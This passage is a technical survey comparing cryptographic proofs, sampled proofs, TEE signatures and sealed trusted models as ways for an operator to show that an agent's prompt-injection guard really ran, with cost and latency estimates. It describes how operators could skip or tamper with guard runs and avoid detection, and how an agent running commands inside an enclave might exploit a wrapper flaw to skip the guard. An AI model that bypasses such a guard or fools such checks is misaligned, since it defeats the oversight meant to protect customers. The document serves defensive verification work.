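Suppose the agent acts as soon as the guard returns the verdict "safe", and the operator proves afterwards that the guard returned it. Before the agent acts, the operator has to send the customer hashes of the page and the verdict. Otherwise, an operator who skipped the guard could later run it on a cleaned-up copy of the page and prove that run instead.

Jing and Qi built zk-MCP, which follows this order (*Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents*, 2025). Two agents exchange messages through the Model Context Protocol as usual, and one of them keeps a copy. After the session, that agent proves how many messages of each of eight types it exchanged, and publishes a hash of every message. An independent auditor checks the proof. If the proof is invalid, the auditor logs a violation, but the messages have already been delivered by then.

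For sessions with eight messages, Jing and Qi report an overhead of less than 4.14%. They also give 4.14% as verification's share of the total time, so it is unclear how long proving takes. The proof covers far less than a proof of a guard's run would. Each message is limited to 64 bytes, and a valid proof doesn't establish that the content was safe or that a particular model wrote it. The hashes may not even hide such short messages, because they include no random number and anyone who guesses a message can check the guess by hashing it.

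A late proof of a guard's run would mainly deter the operator. An operator who has to prove every check has little reason to skip one, and if a proof is missing, the customer has a record to show an auditor or a court. A late proof would do little to deter outsiders who plant text, because they have signed no contract and risk nothing. It also can't undo a payment the agent has already made.

Most of an agent's steps are easier to undo than a payment. The operator could let the agent read, search and draft without waiting, and hold back only the irreversible step until the proofs for all earlier checks have arrived. Assume that the agent needs 2 seconds per page for its own work and the guard half a second, since a proof requires the slower integer version of the guard. The agent then finishes a page every 2.5 seconds. At Sable's estimated 23 seconds per proof, ten GPUs could keep up, and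 four processor cores could verify the proofs as they arrive. After the last page, the customer waits only for the last proof, its download and its verification:

23 + 0.6 + 9 ≈ 33 seconds

This assumes a connection of 1 gigabit per second. At 100 megabits per second, the downloads would queue and the wait would grow to about a minute and a half. The GPU time for proving doesn't change, so the 20 proofs still cost about 32 cents.

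### Proving a random sample of checks

An operator can save most of that money by proving only some of the checks. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, tested this for companies that have to show an auditor which model made a decision. A random share α of the answers gets a full proof. The rest go into a hash chain, a log in which every entry contains a hash of the previous one, so nobody can change an old entry unnoticed. The average time per answer is

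α × proving time + (1 − α) × plain running time

The main test used a tiny model with 110 parameters that predicted people's income bracket from census data. A full proof took 594 milliseconds, while running the model without a proof took 4.7 microseconds.

| Share of answers proved | Average from the formula | Measured average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59.4 ms | 58.79 ms |
| 1% | 5.9 ms | 5.71 ms |
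| 0.1% | 0.6 ms | 1.49 ms |

The last measurement is unreliable because each run had only 300 inputs. At a rate of one proof per thousand inputs, most such runs contain no proof. For a second model, with about 7,800 parameters, the reported average at this rate was even lower than the time needed to run the model without proofs, presumably because no inputs were proved. Even if the 1.49 milliseconds is accurate, it is a 400-fold reduction, far less than the "four orders of magnitude" that Scaramuzza and colleagues state.

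The same formula gives the average price of the reference check if prices replace times. A Sable proof costs about 1.6 cents and a plain run costs 0.014 cents. If the operator proves 1% of checks, the average is 0.03 cents per check, or 0.6 cents for a task with 20 checks.

The operator must not know in advance which checks the customer will pick, or it could run the guard only on those. The customer therefore draws the sample after the operator has committed to its verdicts. If the operator cheated on a share σ of the checks, one random pick misses the cheating with probability 1 − σ. All of k independent picks miss it with probability (1 − σ)ᵏ, so

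chance of catching the operator = 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ

A customer who runs 1,500 tasks a month would generate 30,000 checks. If the operator skipped the guard on 1% of them, 100 proofs would have a 63% chance of catching at least one skipped check. Using 300 proofs, a 1% sample, would raise that chance to 95% and cost about $4.80. But if the operator skipped only one check in 10,000, 300 proofs would have just a 3% chance of catching one.

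Whether sampling deters an operator depends on how much the operator gains by cheating. Skipping a reference check saves 0.014 cents. If the customer samples 1% of checks, any penalty above 1.4 cents per detected skip makes skipping unprofitable. If an attacker pays the operator $1,000 to let one page through, the penalty would have to exceed $100,000. Sampling therefore deters operators who cut costs much better than those who sabotage a particular check.

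The proofs must also cover the checks that the customer actually received. Scaramuzza and colleagues warn of a "deployment integrity gap", in which a company could prove facts about an approved model but run a different one in its live service. A log of every input and answer served would help close this gap, as would a signed statement from a TEE. Scaramuzza and colleagues recommend sampling for long streams of requests, and full proofs when an auditor asks about a particular answer.

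### Proving a random sample of one computation

An operator can also sample within a single check. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the prover commits to the values that pass between all the blocks of a model, and only then learns which blocks it has to prove. For Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, Song reports that the system proved 5 of 163 blocks in 1,259 seconds, with three of the five chosen at random. If half the blocks in a run were wrong, three random blocks would expose it 87.5% of the time, but if only one block were wrong, they would find it only about 2% of the time. *Seal, Then Sample* does not claim that such a small sample authenticates the whole run, but a suspicious customer can ask for proofs of more blocks under the same commitments, up to all of them.

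The random choice of blocks should come from outside the prover, because a prover that derives it from a hash can retry in private until the hash picks only correct blocks. Song puts the time for such a search at 12.5 milliseconds.

Song's own system, FlashProve-Next, samples the ordinary floating-point computation, so the operator doesn't need an integer version of the model:

1. While the model runs, software records the values that go into and come out of its main steps, such as matrix multiplications.
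2. Once the answer is complete, the operator commits to this record.
3. Random numbers select parts of the computation. Parts that take more computing are more likely to be selected.
4. For each selected part, the prover shows that the recorded output follows from the recorded inputs, apart from differences small enough to be rounding errors.

The limits for rounding errors have to be wide enough to accept results from honest operators. In tests with five models, none of 1.85 million honestly computed blocks fell outside the limits. But with a default setting of PyTorch, a common software library for running models, many results fell outside them, including 2,268 of 3,024 in one test. Switching to more precise arithmetic fixed this and slowed the model by 1% to 3%.

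Because a dishonest prover could retry in private, Song takes many samples. If half of the computation is bad, the chance that 105 samples all miss it is 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. Even after 2⁶⁴ attempts, the prover's chance of success would be about 1 in 2⁴¹. FlashProve-Next draws 105 samples from each of three groups, for a total of 315: the processing of the input, the processing that leads to the answer, and the choice of output tokens. The total falls to 153 if an outsider supplies the random numbers.

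The formal guarantee applies only when at least half of the computation in a group is bad, with each part weighted by the work it takes. Lowering this threshold to a tenth would take 2,073 samples and make proving take about 6.6 times as much work. Song defends the default by arguing that the usual ways of saving money make most of the computation bad. In one test, a cheater swapped in a smaller model, and all of the computation counted as bad.

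An operator who wants a guard to pass one particular page could run the whole guard and alter only a few values near the end, since it doesn't need to save computing time. If that makes 1% of a group's computation bad, checking 105 samples detects the tampering about 65% of the time, so an operator who can retry needs about three attempts on average to avoid detection. With outside random numbers the operator gets only one attempt, but checking 51 samples per group would then detect the tampering only 40% of the time. Song explicitly excludes small tampering with the output from the guarantee.

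FlashProve-Next is also slow. For Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, proving one reply with 153 samples took 450 seconds, or 570 with preparation, about 103 times as long as running the model. Verification took 10.8 seconds. The paper also reports a verification time of 10.1 milliseconds, but only for a small test computation with 64 rows. Sable would need only an estimated 23 seconds for a complete proof of the reference guard, which is 13 times larger than Qwen3-0.6B, so sampling alone doesn't make a proof system fast. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FlashProve-Next, which is meant to hide the weights, the operator's private prompts and the model's internal activity, while Sable reveals parts of the computation. Song suggests proving at most 1% of replies to keep the total cost of proving at or below the cost of running the model.

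Several parts are prototypes. The fast verifier can't yet check a proof for a full reply, so a slower Python program does that check. The argument that proofs from the newest version leak nothing is incomplete. A run with a 4-billion-parameter model used only six samples. The largest test, on a 30-billion-parameter model, proved individual matrix calculations without linking them to the reply the user received.

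The user doesn't wait for the proof, but recording the computation adds some delay. An early version cut text generation speed by more than half. The current one slowed a 4-billion-parameter model by 1% to 13% overall. In the most demanding test, with eight requests of 8,192 tokens at once, reading the input took 68% longer. Since a guard spends nearly all its time reading, that slowdown would lengthen the reference check from 0.2 to 0.34 seconds.

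### Letting the hardware sign

A trusted execution environment replaces the proof with a signature. In Jin and colleagues' system, which runs on Amazon's Nitro hardware, a public wrapper program applies the guard to everything that enters or leaves the agent. The hardware hashes this program when it starts, before the developer loads the private agent into it. For every answer, the hardware signs the program's hash together with a hash of the request and the answer. A user can compute the program's hash from the public code and check that it matches the signed one.

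Signing took 98 milliseconds and checking the signature took 5. With the guard's own 547 milliseconds, one check takes 0.65 seconds and 20 checks take 13 seconds. Signing only once for the whole task would reduce this to about 11 seconds, compared with 8.4 seconds for the same guard without a TEE. In Jin and colleagues' tests of cheating, users would have detected all 10 attempts to change the guard's code, all 100 altered signatures and all 100 altered answers. The machine cost 19 cents an hour, 18 times as much as a small ordinary one that could run the agent, because the enclave has to keep all its software in memory.

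Jin and colleagues warn that the signature does not prove safety, and they describe a way around the guard. The hardware doesn't hash the private agent, so an agent that can run commands inside the enclave might exploit a flaw in the wrapper and skip the guard. They suggest letting developers load prompts but not programs.

The guard in their experiment, Llama Guard, ran outside the enclave, and the wrapper called it through another company's API. The signature therefore showed that the wrapper had sent the request, but the user still had to trust that company to run the advertised model. Zhang and colleagues' audit of resellers gives reason for caution about that. The test inputs were chat prompts, which were probably much shorter than the reference page.

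An operator needs a GPU that supports TEEs to run the reference guard inside one at full speed. Song cites measurements on an H100 in which TEE protection reduced throughput by 2.9% with 64 requests at a time and by 15.4% with a single request. With the 15.4% reduction, the reference check would take about 0.24 seconds.

Song objects that a TEE only moves the customer's trust to the chip maker. The customer relies on the maker's signing keys and firmware, and on the chip's resistance to *side channels*. These are indirect traces of a computation, such as its timing, power use or electromagnetic emissions, from which an observer may be able to infer secrets. Scaramuzza and colleagues add that a side-channel attack or a bug in the processor's internal code can break both secrecy and correctness. If a signing key leaks, whoever has it can sign false statements about any program, and customers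 cannot tell them from genuine ones.

Large companies have accepted this trade-off. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Apple, Google and Meta all run language models in such environments. Their users have to trust the hardware manufacturer, outside network operators and the systems that monitor for abuse, among others.

### A model as the trusted third party

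Two companies need multi-party computation only if they can't find someone they both trust with their data. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving this role to a language model in a sealed environment. The parties agree on the model, the prompt, and the permitted inputs and outputs. For example, a hospital and a security firm could run the firm's guard model on a patient's message in this environment and allow it to output only "safe" or "unsafe".

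The proposal depends on three assumptions:

- The model keeps nothing from one run to the next.
- Data can enter and leave only along fixed paths, and the parties can verify that the agreed model, prompt and limits are in force.
- The model is trustworthy and good enough at the task.

If these assumptions hold, a check costs about as much as an ordinary run of the model and needs one exchange of messages. Two servers running the reference check under MPC would need at least 22 minutes and exchange terabytes of data. Shumailov and colleagues expect MPC to remain cheaper for small, well-defined calculations, such as counting how many age groups two companies' customers have in common. *Auditor in a box*, an online post that builds on their proposal, adds that MPC requires a formal description of the computation. That is hard to write for a question such as whether an email contains instructions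 to an agent.

Shumailov and colleagues admit that the guarantees are heuristic and weaker than those of cryptography. Limiting the outputs does put a firm cap on what the verdict can leak. If a run can only end in "safe" or "unsafe", even a malicious model can reveal at most one bit through its verdict, though it might reveal more through side channels. There is no comparable guarantee that the verdict is correct. Planted text can fool this model like any other guard, and attackers can prepare such text more easily if they have the model's weights. But when the environment is a TEE, full verification requires an open model, so the parties have to choose between a model they can fully verify and one whose weights are hidden from attackers.

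In an early test of the idea, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, judged whether graphs were coloured so that no two connected nodes had the same colour. It was right on 35% of 1,000 random graphs and recognised only 14% of the correct colourings. Current models would probably do much better, but a short ordinary program makes no mistakes on this task. Gemini was better at writing such a program than at answering directly.

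The first assumption is hard to meet on GPUs. In 2025, Shumailov and colleagues wrote that the TEEs in Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips could not guarantee that data in the GPU's memory stayed confidential or that a run left nothing behind. Operators would have to isolate the machine and might have to switch it off and on between runs, which would take far longer than the check.

### What each option adds to the reference check

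The delays in the table are in addition to the guard's own running time of 0.2 seconds per check, or 4 seconds for 20 checks. With Sable, the delay comes from the slower integer version of the guard.

| Option | Added to one check | Added to 20 checks | When the evidence arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sable proof for every check, afterwards | 0.3 s | 7 s | At least 33 s after the check |
| Sable proof for every check, with the payment on hold | 0.3 s | 7 s, then 33 s before the payment | Before the payment |
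| Sable proof for 1% of checks, afterwards | 0.3 s | 7 s | Later, and only for the sample |
| FlashProve-Next | up to 0.14 s | up to 2.7 s | Later; no measured time for a guard this large |
| Guard in a GPU's TEE, one signature per check | 0.14 s | 2.8 s | With each verdict |
| Guard in a GPU's TEE, one signature per task | 0.04 s | 0.8 s | At the end of the task |
| Model as trusted third party in a TEE | 0.14 s | 2.8 s | With each verdict |

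The last row assumes one signature per check and no restart between runs. With the TEE options, 20 checks take 4.8 to 6.8 seconds in total, within the 10-second limit. With Sable, they take about 11 seconds even if nobody waits for a proof, so the operator would need a faster integer guard or a second GPU to share the reading.
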